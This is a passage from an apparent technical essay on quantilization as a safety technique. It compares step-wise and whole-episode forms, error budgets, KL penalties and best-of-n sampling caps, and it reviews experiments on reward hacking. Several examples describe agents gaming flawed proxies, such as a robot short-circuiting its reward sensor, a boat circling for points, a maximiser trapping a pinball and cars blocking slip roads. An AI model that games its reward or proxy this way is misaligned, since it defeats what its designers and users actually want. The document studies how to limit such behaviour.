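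The split action can still cause problems. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. The first always scores 5. The second leads to a further choice that scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. With *q* = 3/4, the top fraction consists of the episodes that score 5 or 10, so the whole-episode agent takes the first action with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3.

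If a step-wise agent expects to score 10 after taking the second action, it ranks that action first and so takes it at least half the time, whatever its fraction. With a fraction of 3/4 at the first step, it takes the second action with probability 2/3. The episode that scores 10 is then 8/3 times as likely as under the reference policy, whereas the whole-episode agent can make it at most 4/3 times as likely.

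### Fractions that work for every score

A version of the commenter's question arises in financial mathematics. Average Value-at-Risk is the mean of the worst fraction of possible losses, and a quantilizer's expected proxy utility is the mean of the best fraction of possible scores, so they are the same quantity with the sign reversed. Shapiro (2014), in *Rectangular sets of probability measures*, expresses Average Value-at-Risk as the highest expected loss an adversary can cause without raising any probability density above 1/α times the reference density. A quantilizer has the same cap, with *q* in place of α. Applying Average Value-at-Risk stage by stage corresponds to step-wise quantilization.

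Shapiro points out that the stage-by-stage value is not always larger than the whole-episode value. This is surprising because a step-wise agent with fraction *q* at each of two steps has a cap of 1/*q*² over the episode, while the whole-episode agent's cap is only 1/*q*.

Suppose the reference policy takes action A with probability 1/4 and action B with probability 3/4. A always scores 1. After B, the policy makes a second choice that scores 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. Half of all episodes score 1, so a whole-episode quantilizer with *q* = 1/2 always scores 1. A step-wise quantilizer with *q* = 1/2 takes each first action half the time, but after B it can only double the chance of scoring, to 2/3, so its average score is about 0.83. The whole-episode quantilizer can raise the chance of scoring after B from 1/3 to 1 without more than doubling any episode's probability, because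 it takes B less often than the reference policy does.

With two stages and at least three equally likely options at each, step-wise fractions that the designer fixes in advance can match whole-episode quantilization for every possible score only if the whole-episode agent is an imitator or a maximiser. This follows from a result Shapiro proves about sets of distributions that treat all outcomes alike, as a uniform cap does. In this setting, such a set breaks down into separate stages for every objective only if it contains nothing but the reference distribution or always gives the maximum.

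### Separate and shared error budgets

The comparison so far takes the fractions as given. A designer can instead start from an error budget and ask which form has the best worst case. The theorem for one decision gives the answer for two kinds of budget.

Suppose first that every history has its own budget. After any history *h* leading to step *t*, the reference policy's average hidden cost at that step is at most ε*ₜ*, whatever the costs are after other histories. Let *G*(*h*) be the best true utility the agent can guarantee from *h*, excluding hidden costs already incurred.

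At the last step, the agent has one decision left, so quantilizing is optimal, and the threshold equation gives both the fraction and the guarantee. One step earlier, the adversary's choice of costs doesn't reduce what it can do later. Action *a* therefore leads to the guarantee *G*(*ha*) in any case, and the agent again faces a single decision, with *G*(*ha*) as the score. Repeating the argument back to the start gives

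Σ *D*(*a* | *h*) max(*G*(*ha*) − *G*(*h*), 0) = ε*ₜ*,

where *G* equals the proxy utility once the episode is complete. In a random world, *G*(*ha*) is the average guarantee over the possible next observations.

Step-wise quantilization is therefore the best policy of any kind under separate budgets. The agent has to rank actions by their guaranteed value, which subtracts the worst-case cost of the later steps, and this ranking can differ from one by expected proxy utility. The fraction it uses also varies with the history. If all the available actions have nearly the same guaranteed value, the agent imitates the reference policy.

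Suppose that one budget ε limits the average hidden cost of the whole episode, as Appel's rule also assumes when the utility functions are over complete histories. In a deterministic world, each episode is a single option, so whole-episode quantilization is optimal by the theorem for one decision. The step-wise agent in the commenter's question is therefore the right agent for a different set of utility functions.

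Shared and separate budgets can both cover harm from a combination of moves, because the harm assigned to an action may depend on everything that came before it. They differ in how much weight they give to harm that follows an unlikely history. Suppose a person cleaning a bucket pours in bleach with probability 0.1, then adds ammonia with probability 0.1, and the resulting gas does 1 unit of harm. This harm adds 0.01 to a shared budget, whereas with separate budgets, the budget for the step after the bleach must be at least 0.1, even though people seldom reach that step. More generally, a shared budget of ε allows average harm of up to ε/*D*(*h*) at the step after *h*, where *D*(*h*) is the probability that the reference policy reaches *h*.

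The two coin choices show how much this matters. Each entry in the table gives the best policy and its guaranteed true utility. The table also includes a third assumption, under which the adversary can use the full budget after every history simultaneously.

| Budget | Total of 0.2 | Total of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, half at each step | Heads twice: 1.6 | Heads twice: 1.4 |
| Shared over the episode | Heads twice: 1.2 | Anything but two tails: 0.93 |
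| Full amount after every history | Heads twice: 0.8 | Heads, then a coin toss: 0.3 |

With a total of 0.2, all three assumptions lead to the same behaviour, so an observer could not tell from the agent's choices which budget it was using. Its designer would still expect very different worst cases. With a total of 0.3, the agent gives equal probability to the three episodes that contain heads if the budget is shared, whereas with separate budgets it still chooses heads both times.

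In a random world, the best policy under a shared budget also depends on whether the hidden costs belong to policies or to trajectories. If they belong to policies, the agent should quantilize over policies. If they belong to trajectories, the agent's worst case depends on the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any trajectory.

In the earlier example, an agent sees one of 10,000 pictures and has to name what is in it. The picture's probability cancels from the factor, leaving only the factor for the answer. So the best policy quantilizes the answer to each picture, with the same fraction for all of them. With a fraction of 0.1, it names every picture correctly, unlike the quantilizer over independently drawn policies. Step-wise quantilization is optimal here, even under a shared budget, because each episode contains only one decision.

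### Rectangular sets

Researchers in robust control, who plan for systems whose behaviour they know only roughly, call the separate kind of uncertainty rectangular, a term from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, applied it to Markov decision processes in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from an allowed set. The uncertainty is rectangular if the possible models of the whole process are all the combinations of allowed one-step models. Iyengar describes this as a form of independence, since the adversary's choice at one time doesn't limit its later choices.

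Rectangularity lets planners work backwards. The value of a state is the highest worst-case value of any action, counting the immediate reward and the value of the next state. In Iyengar's proof, the adversary's later choices don't affect the immediate reward and its present choice doesn't restrict the later ones, so the planner can work out the worst case for the future first and then for the present. The same step turned the separate budgets into a series of single decisions.

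*Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) defines rectangularity for sets of utility functions, a setting closer to quantilization, and also connects it to whether an optimal plan stays optimal over time. Separate error budgets give a rectangular set, but a shared budget doesn't, because any cost the adversary assigns after one history leaves less of the budget for the others.

In Iyengar's setting, as in Appel and Kosoy's, the agent never needs to randomise. It still needs to when each history has a separate error budget, because all the actions available after that history share the budget.

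Rectangularity also affects whether the agent can replan. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) reports Epstein and Schneider's result that decisions are dynamically consistent if the set is rectangular, closed and convex, and meets one more technical condition. An agent with separate budgets can calculate a new plan after every step using only the current history and its budgets. An agent with a shared budget also has to keep track of the other branches, as Appel's update rule does.

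A designer with a shared budget might therefore replace the set it defines with a larger, rectangular one. Shapiro shows that such a set exists under quite general conditions. For a shared error budget, the smallest such set is the third assumption in the coin table, which lowers the guarantee from 1.2 to 0.8 when the budget is 0.2. This makes the calculation simpler, but it assumes an adversary that can use the same budget repeatedly. Iyengar also warns that rectangularity is not always appropriate and is particularly troublesome when the process never ends, though this is not a serious problem if the agent uses only stationary policies.

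The alternative is to solve the problem with the shared budget. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) keeps the transition probabilities fixed and lets the reward function vary within a set distance of a nominal one. It shows that planning for the worst of these reward functions amounts to penalising the agent according to how often it visits each state. In the paper's numerical experiments, the resulting policies were less conservative than those for rectangular uncertainty. Kosoy's state-frequency quantilization has the same structure, with one budget for the hidden penalties on all the states.

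### What the states remember

State-frequency quantilization reduces to ordinary quantilization when the agent can freely choose the frequencies of the states. The three simple cases differ in how much each state records about the past.

The first case is a single decision with lasting consequences. Suppose each action always leads to its own state, where the agent stays forever. The starting state has the same frequency under every policy, and the ratio for every other state is the factor by which the agent raises the probability of the action leading there. The agent should therefore quantilize over actions. Its budget is ε/λ, where λ is the discount factor, because the choice affects only the steps after the first. In the example with five actions, ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.5 give a budget of 0.1, so *q* = 0.1.

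The second case is a series of identical, independent games in which the state records only the latest move. The agent can play the moves with any frequencies, so the best policy samples each move from the top fraction of the reference distribution. This is step-wise quantilization with the same fraction in every game. Kosoy presented her form as essentially a generalisation of it.

In the third case, the world is deterministic, every state records the full history, and a finished episode stays in its final state. The ratio for a finished episode is then the factor by which the agent makes that episode more likely. The ratio for an unfinished history is an average of the ratios for the episodes that continue it, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The policy's worst case therefore depends only on the cap over episodes, and the solution is whole-episode quantilization with the discounted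 reward as the score.

Adding memory to the states moves Kosoy's form from step-wise towards whole-episode quantilization. The boat whose state includes whether its engine is hot falls between the two.

### Why a Kullback–Leibler penalty behaves differently

The step-wise and whole-episode versions are identical for an agent that is penalised for its KL divergence from the reference policy, provided that it calculates the value of later steps correctly. This agent maximises its expected proxy utility minus β times the divergence, where β is a positive constant. For one decision, the solution is the smoother rule that multiplies each reference probability by *e*^(*U*/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

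The reason is the chain rule for KL divergence. The agent's factor for a trajectory is the product of its factors for the separate actions, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so

total divergence = Σ*ₜ* (average divergence of the agent's action probabilities at step *t*),

where the agent's own behaviour determines how much each history counts in the average. Each history contributes a separate term, and the agent can optimise the last step first and work backwards. A cap has no such decomposition. It depends on the largest product over all trajectories, so how much the agent may raise a probability at one step depends on what it does at the others.

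Let *W*(*h*) be the highest value the agent can reach from *h*, counting the penalties still to come. In a deterministic world, the one-decision solution gives the soft Bellman recursion,

*W*(*h*) = β ln Σ *D*(*a* | *h*) *e*^(*W*(*ha*)/β),

with *W* equal to *U* at the end of the episode. The agent takes action *a* with probability *D*(*a* | *h*) *e*^((*W*(*ha*) − *W*(*h*))/β). When we multiply these probabilities along an episode, every intermediate *W* cancels. What remains is the episode's reference probability multiplied by *e*^((*U* − *W*(start))/β), which is the solution for the whole episode.

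The whole-episode quantilizer uses *V* in the same way, and its intermediate values cancel too. But *V* is a probability that can take many values between 0 and 1 at one step, and a quantilizer's cut can't reproduce them all. The exponential rule can reproduce any positive weight, so its step-wise form is the same kind of rule as its whole-episode form.

Suppose two heads score 2, every other pair of coin choices scores 0, and β = 1. The whole-episode solution chooses two heads with probability 0.711. The table shows what a step-wise agent does when it assigns different values to having chosen heads first. In every row, the agent applies the exponential rule correctly to the second choice.

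| How the agent values a first choice of heads | Value | Heads first | Two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score if the reference policy continues | 1 | 0.731 | 0.644 |
| Expected score if the agent continues | 1.762 | 0.853 | 0.752 |
| Soft Bellman value | 1.434 | 0.807 | 0.711 |

The soft value is the expected score under the agent's own continuation, 1.762, minus the penalty of 0.328 that it incurs at the second choice. An agent that leaves out this later penalty assigns too high a probability to choosing heads first.

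When the world is random, the agent takes the ordinary average of *W* over the next observation. Exponentially weighting whole trajectories would give a different answer because it would also raise the probability of lucky observations, which the agent can't control. The chain rule still holds, so the recursion gives the best policy under the whole-episode penalty.

The two forms coincide only if they penalise divergence at the same rate at every step. They don't coincide if each step has its own limit on divergence. A limit on the total lets the agent use most of the permitted divergence at one important moment, as the silent teachers trained by Cohen and colleagues did at the start of their conversations.

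Results on risk measures suggest that this property is close to unique. The soft value is the entropic risk measure used in finance, with the sign reversed. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) cites a proof that the entropic measure with a constant parameter is the only dynamic convex risk measure that is law-invariant, time-consistent and relevant. A measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of the outcomes, and time-consistent if its evaluations at different times do not contradict each other. Relevance roughly means that the measure is sensitive to every possible loss, and *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes that law-invariant convex measures always are. Average Value-at-Risk is convex and law-invariant, so it must fail time consistency.

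The threshold equation leads to a similar conclusion. It defines *b* as the level at which the average of max(*U* − *b*, 0) equals the budget. Finance defines shortfall risk measures by equations of this form, with other loss functions in place of the maximum. *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (2026) proves that a dynamic shortfall measure with a strictly increasing loss function is time-consistent only if the function is linear or exponential. In the threshold equation, a linear function would give imitation and an exponential one would give the KL rule. The theorem doesn't cover the quantilizer, because its function is flat below the threshold, but the coin choices show that a quantilizer with a shared budget is also time-inconsistent.

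Over a very long series of independent games, a whole-episode quantilizer comes to resemble the KL rule. Each point the agent already has multiplies its chance of reaching the top fraction by nearly the same factor, so it weights its moves almost exponentially by the points they earn. In the number-naming game with 2,500 rounds and a *q* of around 10⁻⁶⁷, the agent is about 3.4 times as likely in any one round to name a number near 1 as a number near 0.

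A designer who chooses the KL penalty for its consistency gives up most of the protection against rare disasters. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can raise a one-in-a-million risk to at most one in 100,000. A KL-penalised agent whose divergence from the reference distribution is 2.3 nats, the maximum for that quantilizer, can raise the same risk to about one in five if the proxy rates the disaster highly enough.

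## Sampling in practice, and what tests have found

Designers rarely have a list of all the options with their reference probabilities. Usually they can only draw options from the reference distribution, for example by asking a language model for another answer, and score the results. This is enough to approximate a quantilizer. The agent picks one option at random from the best *k* of *n* draws, as in the earlier example of drawing 1,000 plans and choosing among the best 100. The fraction *q* is then roughly *k*/*n*, and the cap is at most *n*/*k* even with few draws.

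### Why the cap holds for small samples

Each of the *n* draws turns out to be option *a* with probability *D*(*a*). Whatever the other draws are, the procedure picks any particular draw with probability at most 1/*k*. The probability that the first draw is *a* and that the procedure picks it is therefore at most *D*(*a*)/*k*, and the same is true of every other draw. Adding these up gives

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *n* × *D*(*a*)/*k*.

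With an error budget of ε, the average hidden cost is at most *n*ε/*k*. The proof of this bound doesn't use the ranking, so noisy scores can't raise it, although they do reduce utility.

A small sample also lowers utility. If proxy utility is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference distribution, the best *k* of *n* draws average 1 − (*k* + 1)/(2(*n* + 1)). Every row of the table has a cap of 10, and the last column assumes an error budget of 0.005.

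| Procedure | Average proxy utility | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 0.909 | 0.859 |
| One of the best 2 of 20 | 0.929 | 0.879 |
| One of the best 10 of 100 | 0.946 | 0.896 |
| Exact top tenth | 0.95 | 0.9 |

The small samples do worse because their threshold varies from one sample to the next. Sometimes all ten draws are mediocre, and the agent has to take one of them. An option at the 80th percentile, which an exact top tenth excludes, is still 1.3 times as likely under best-of-10 as under the reference distribution. An option at the 95th percentile is only 6.3 times as likely, although the cap allows ten times.

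The first row is best-of-*n*, a common way to get better answers from a language model by generating *n* answers and returning the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives the density of its output as *nu*^(*n* − 1), where *u* is the score's percentile under the reference model. The density is highest at *u* = 1, where it equals *n*, so the cap is *n*. The output's average percentile is *n*/(*n* + 1), so matching the exact top tenth's average of 0.95 takes 19 draws and therefore a cap of 19. A designer who can take more draws should keep several good ones and choose among them at random.

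If the number of draws varies, the average number replaces *n* in the cap. An operator who reruns a model until an answer passes some threshold has a cap equal to the average number of tries, though possibly nobody recorded it. Khalaf and colleagues propose a version of best-of-*n* with a random number of draws, as a substitute that takes less computation than the smoother rule that weights options exponentially by their score. With ten draws on average, it scores 0.901 in the uniform example, compared with 0.900 for the exponential rule with the same cap.

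### Selecting again

Suppose a designer trains the reference model to imitate the selected answers, then selects again from the retrained model. If the first selection had a cap of 10 and the imitation is perfect, the retrained model makes no answer more than ten times as likely as the original did. A second selection with the same cap can make an answer up to 100 times as likely as it was under the original model.

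Repeated selection reaches the limit easily, because the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth. Likewise, the best of ten answers that were each the best of ten is the best of 100. With uniform utility and an error budget of 0.005, the guarantee is 0.9 after one round, 0.495 after two and about −4 after three. Someone who knows only that the third round kept the best tenth would have no reason to think it more extreme than the first.

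The designer can reset the bound by measuring the average hidden cost again under the retrained model, without relying on the proxy. If it is still 0.005, the next selection raises it to at most 0.05, regardless of earlier selections. Remeasuring is the only option if the imitation is imperfect, because the retrained model may then produce answers that the original never would, and no cap relative to the original exists.

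Selecting repeatedly within an answer raises the cap on how much likelier any answer can become than under the reference distribution, just as selecting over several rounds does. Suppose a program writes an answer in ten blocks, drawing four continuations for each block and keeping the best before moving on. It generates as much text as best-of-four over complete answers, but its cap is 4¹⁰, or about a million, instead of 4. Khalaf and colleagues point to a related method that resamples partly finished reasoning at each step.

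In return, the block version gets a much higher score. If the score is the sum of ten independent parts, each uniform between 0 and 1, choosing block by block averages 8.0, compared with 5.9 for the best of four complete answers and 5 for a single draw. Matching 8.0 with complete answers would take the best of roughly 2,000. Block selection therefore reaches that average with about 500 times less text, but its cap is about 500 times higher. As with step-wise quantilization generally, the cap matters less if all harm comes from single blocks and the reference model stays within budget after every possible beginning.

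### An agent with a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), contains the earliest test of a quantilizing agent in this literature. They studied agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. They prove that without any assumption about the errors, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Without such an assumption, the robot cannot tell whether the reading in the shower or the one in the kitchen is faulty.

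They therefore assume that at most a fraction *f* of states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful: for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ. Their quantilizing agent explores until it has seen every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, then goes there and stays.

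At least a share 1 − δ of the states has a true reward of δ or more, so the chance of landing in a corrupt state is at most *f*/(1 − δ). In the worst case, a corrupt state is worth nothing and every other candidate is worth δ. The agent's average true reward is then at least

δ(1 − *f*/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √*f*, which guarantees the agent at least (1 − √*f*)² out of a possible 1. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, that is about 0.94. Bayesian agents that reason about the corruption and then maximise can still get almost nothing under the same assumptions, because in the worst case the states they settle in are the corrupt ones.

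This agent quantilizes over the state it settles in, with a uniform reference distribution over states. Its threshold is a fixed reward instead of a fixed fraction, so its cap depends on how many states meet the threshold. Randomising over states instead of actions can change the result. Suppose one action leads to a good state and a hundred others lead to the same corrupt state, which has a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that randomises over actions almost always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that randomises over states ends up there half the time.

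Everitt and colleagues also define an agent for worlds where no single state gives a lasting reward. This agent finds high-scoring policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states, and chooses among them with probability proportional to the size of each policy's set. The sets have to be separate because high-scoring policies may otherwise all be different ways of visiting the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues consider this version impractical because it requires estimating the value of every stationary policy.

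Their experiments used the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The comparison agents used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error. Some made occasional random moves, while others used a softmax rule, which picks higher-valued actions more often. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

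| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, with an observed reward of about 0.92. The quantilizing agent did far better in most conditions, but its results varied greatly between runs because it settled permanently on one tile in each run.

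The column for one goal tile is odd. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they admit the same two tiles. An agent that chose evenly between those tiles would average 0.45 at each threshold. The same calculation gives 0.6 for two goal tiles and 0.72 for four, close to what the agents achieved. But the 0.049 in the one-goal column is far too low to be chance over 100 runs. The difference probably comes from how the program explored or estimated rewards, not from quantilization itself.

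The experiment shows that choosing at random among good states helps when few states are corrupt and the world is small enough for an agent to visit every state. It involved no human reference behaviour and no harm that builds up over several steps. The paper only speculates about the boat race, where going in circles scored about 20 per cent more than winning. It suggests that a quantilizer might have to give up only that extra score to choose among many winning policies.

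### Imitating the best recordings

Carey tested quantilization with human demonstrations. He ranked recordings of complete episodes by proxy reward, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to imitate them. The comparison was with a network that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy. There were three tasks:

- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finishing line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. Carey used 901 recordings. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
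- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward at the ankle. There were 3,835 recordings. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, while the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. There were 380 recordings. The maximiser trapped the ball.

The quantilizers got more true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also got substantially more than the imitator, but those with larger fractions did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore holds for both baselines only in Hopper.

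Lowering *q* had no clear effect in Video Pinball, even on the proxy reward. Quantilization should have worked best there, because it is the only one of the three games where the proxy never understates the true reward, as the basic guarantee requires. A likely reason for the lack of effect is that one per cent of 380 recordings is only about four games, too little data for a network learning to play from screen images. In this design, a smaller *q* means both stronger selection and less training data, so the effects of the two can't be separated in the results.

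The networks may also have broken the cap. In Hopper, Carey's agent moved each joint by the average of the network's predicted movements instead of sampling one. If half the demonstrators pushed a joint forward and half pushed it back, the agent would hold it still, which none of them did. The guarantee covers an agent that samples from the selected demonstrations, so these results are evidence about imitating good recordings more than about the 1/*q* bound. Carey warns that the guarantee applies to the exact quantilizer, which his agents only approximate. He quantilized whole episodes and didn't test selection at each step or limits on state frequencies.

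### Best-of-*n* and flawed reward models

There is much more evidence on best-of-*n*, where the usual proxy is a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In the synthetic test by Khalaf and colleagues, a small language model wrote 60,000 answers to one prompt. The proxy agreed with the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, which it ranked in reverse. As *n* grew, the true reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. The same pattern appeared in some runs of a second test, which used reward models trained on noisy preferences.

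A quantilizer would show this pattern too. Suppose an answer's true utility equals its percentile up to the 95th and is zero above that. Imitation then averages 0.45. Best-of-*n* peaks at 0.62 with four draws and falls to 0.07 with 50. An exact quantilizer peaks at 0.69, with *q* at about 0.31, and falls to zero at *q* = 0.05. At its peak, the quantilizer makes any answer at most about 3.2 times as likely as imitation does, compared with 4 times for best-of-four, but its results still depend on choosing *q* well.

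Khalaf and colleagues find that setting by calibrating on a set of answers with known true rewards. The search would be easy if the true reward under best-of-*n* had at most one turning point. This holds when the true reward rises to a single peak along the ranking and then falls, but their theorem as printed is too strong because it also covers cases where this fails. For example, if the true reward of an answer at percentile *u* is *u* − *u*¹⁰ + *u*¹⁰⁰, its average rises from 0.42 with one draw to 0.55 with four, falls to 0.45 with 25 and rises again to 0.58 with 100. When the true reward might not have a single peak, a designer should test the whole range of settings they could use.

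In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) explain the rise and fall by bounding how far best-of-*n* falls short of a good comparison policy. One part of the bound shrinks as *n* grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other part grows with √*n* times the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference model, and they prove that best-of-*n* can lose this much. This growth is slower than the factor of *n* that an error budget allows, because the bound assumes a limit on squared errors.

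On grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-*n* first rose and then fell as the number of sampled answers grew, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same pattern and attributes the decline to atypical answers, which the reward model scores using spurious correlations because its training data covered them poorly.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that weights each answer by how far its score exceeds a threshold, the rule Appel derived for a limit on root-mean-square error. The program estimates the threshold from one set of draws, then accepts answers from a second set with a probability proportional to the excess. Separate parameters control how strongly it selects and how many answers it draws, so extra computation only makes the sampling more exact. In the maths test, its accuracy didn't decline with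 more draws. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best *k* of *n* has the same advantage if the designer raises *k* and *n* together. Best-of-*n* lacks it because each extra draw also raises the cap.

Training on a flawed signal can go wrong in the same way as selecting with one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulates policies that learn from an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. With an initial hacked share of 0.1, both correctness and the checker's reward improved. With a share of 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and with 0.5 it fell from the start. Such training has no fixed cap, but the dependence on the starting share fits quantilization theory, since selection makes things worse when many high-scoring options are flawed.

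None of these experiments measures how much performance a highly capable system would lose by quantilizing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects the loss to be too great, because weaker optimisation restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, but it does not test this. The claim is plausible for tasks in which the reference distribution hardly ever succeeds, but much less so for tasks in which one in ten attempts drawn from it already does well.

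### Limits on actions and limits on state frequencies

Laidlaw and colleagues came closest to comparing step-wise and state-frequency quantilization. They trained agents on a flawed proxy with a penalty for departing from a base policy, which corresponds to the reference policy in quantilization. One version penalised differences in action probabilities in each state, and the others penalised differences in how often the agent visited each state or state-action pair.

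Four of their five environments involve long series of decisions. Self-driving cars regulate traffic, and the proxy rewards high average speed instead of short journeys. A government sets lockdown rules in a pandemic, with a proxy that leaves out political costs. A controller gives insulin to diabetes patients, with a proxy that rewards spending less on insulin. A robot on a small grid waters tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered to it. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the chi-squared version of each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

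| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on state frequencies | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Penalty on state-action frequencies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agents did far worse than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway could flow freely. The penalty on state-action frequencies beat the one on actions in all four environments. In the glucose simulation, for example, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step barely differs from the base policy in its actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The penalty on state-action frequencies captures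 this drift because it depends directly on how often the agent visits each state.

Counting only states did worse than the penalty on actions in the traffic environment. In the fifth environment, a chat model gives a single answer, so limiting actions and limiting frequencies are equivalent. Training with the penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94, while training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16.

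These results favour penalties on frequencies over penalties on actions when decisions build on each other, but they don't test Kosoy's method, because the penalties limit the average ratio, not the largest one. The published figures also use each method's best penalty strength, judged by the true reward, which a designer couldn't observe. This matters less for the frequency penalties, which performed well over a wider range of strengths.

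Liu and colleagues report that their agents, which plan for the worst reward function with a given correlation, achieved higher worst-case reward than Laidlaw's in five environments. They also found that robustness depends heavily on accurate estimates of the frequencies.

### Signs that a build is going wrong

The clearest sign of over-optimisation is a proxy score that keeps rising while independent checks get worse. The checks must use something that plays no part in the selection, such as human review of a random sample of outputs. Waiting for the proxy to level off doesn't work because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, the true reward may start to fall first.

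Before deploying anything, a designer can run such a check by drawing a few thousand options from the reference distribution, having people judge them, and calculating the average hidden cost among the top half, the top tenth and the top hundredth. If the average cost in the top tenth is close to ten times the overall average, nearly all of the harm lies there, and an agent that samples from that tenth will come close to its worst case. Good results are weaker evidence than bad ones, because a few thousand options can't rule out rare disasters.

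Another bad sign is that nobody can state the cap over a whole episode. For a sampling system, someone should be able to calculate it by listing every selection and multiplying their caps. Suppose developers retrain a model once on the top tenth of its outputs. The model then writes each answer in ten blocks, keeping the best of four candidates for each block, and a user picks the best of five answers. The cap relative to the original model is 10 × 4¹⁰ × 5, or about 52 million, though no single selection has a cap above ten.

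An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no draws to count. Its developers can compare its probabilities with the reference model's on sampled outputs, but they may miss the largest ratio if it belongs to an output too rare to appear in the sample. Limiting something other than behaviour doesn't help either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of limiting how much someone may edit a model's instructions, since a small edit can greatly change the model's behaviour.

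A designer should be suspicious if small changes in *q* greatly change the results. In the example with uniform utility, doubling or halving the best *q* barely lowered the guarantee. A sharp change suggests that a few options dominate the top of the ranking, or that the sample is so small that adding or removing one recording matters. If the results differ between settings that should select the same options, as with one goal tile in the grid experiment, the program probably has a fault. Even if the results change smoothly, *q* may be wrong. *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking that unfolds over several steps, notes that the right strength for such a limit is hard to judge when the overseer can't detect the hacking as it happens.
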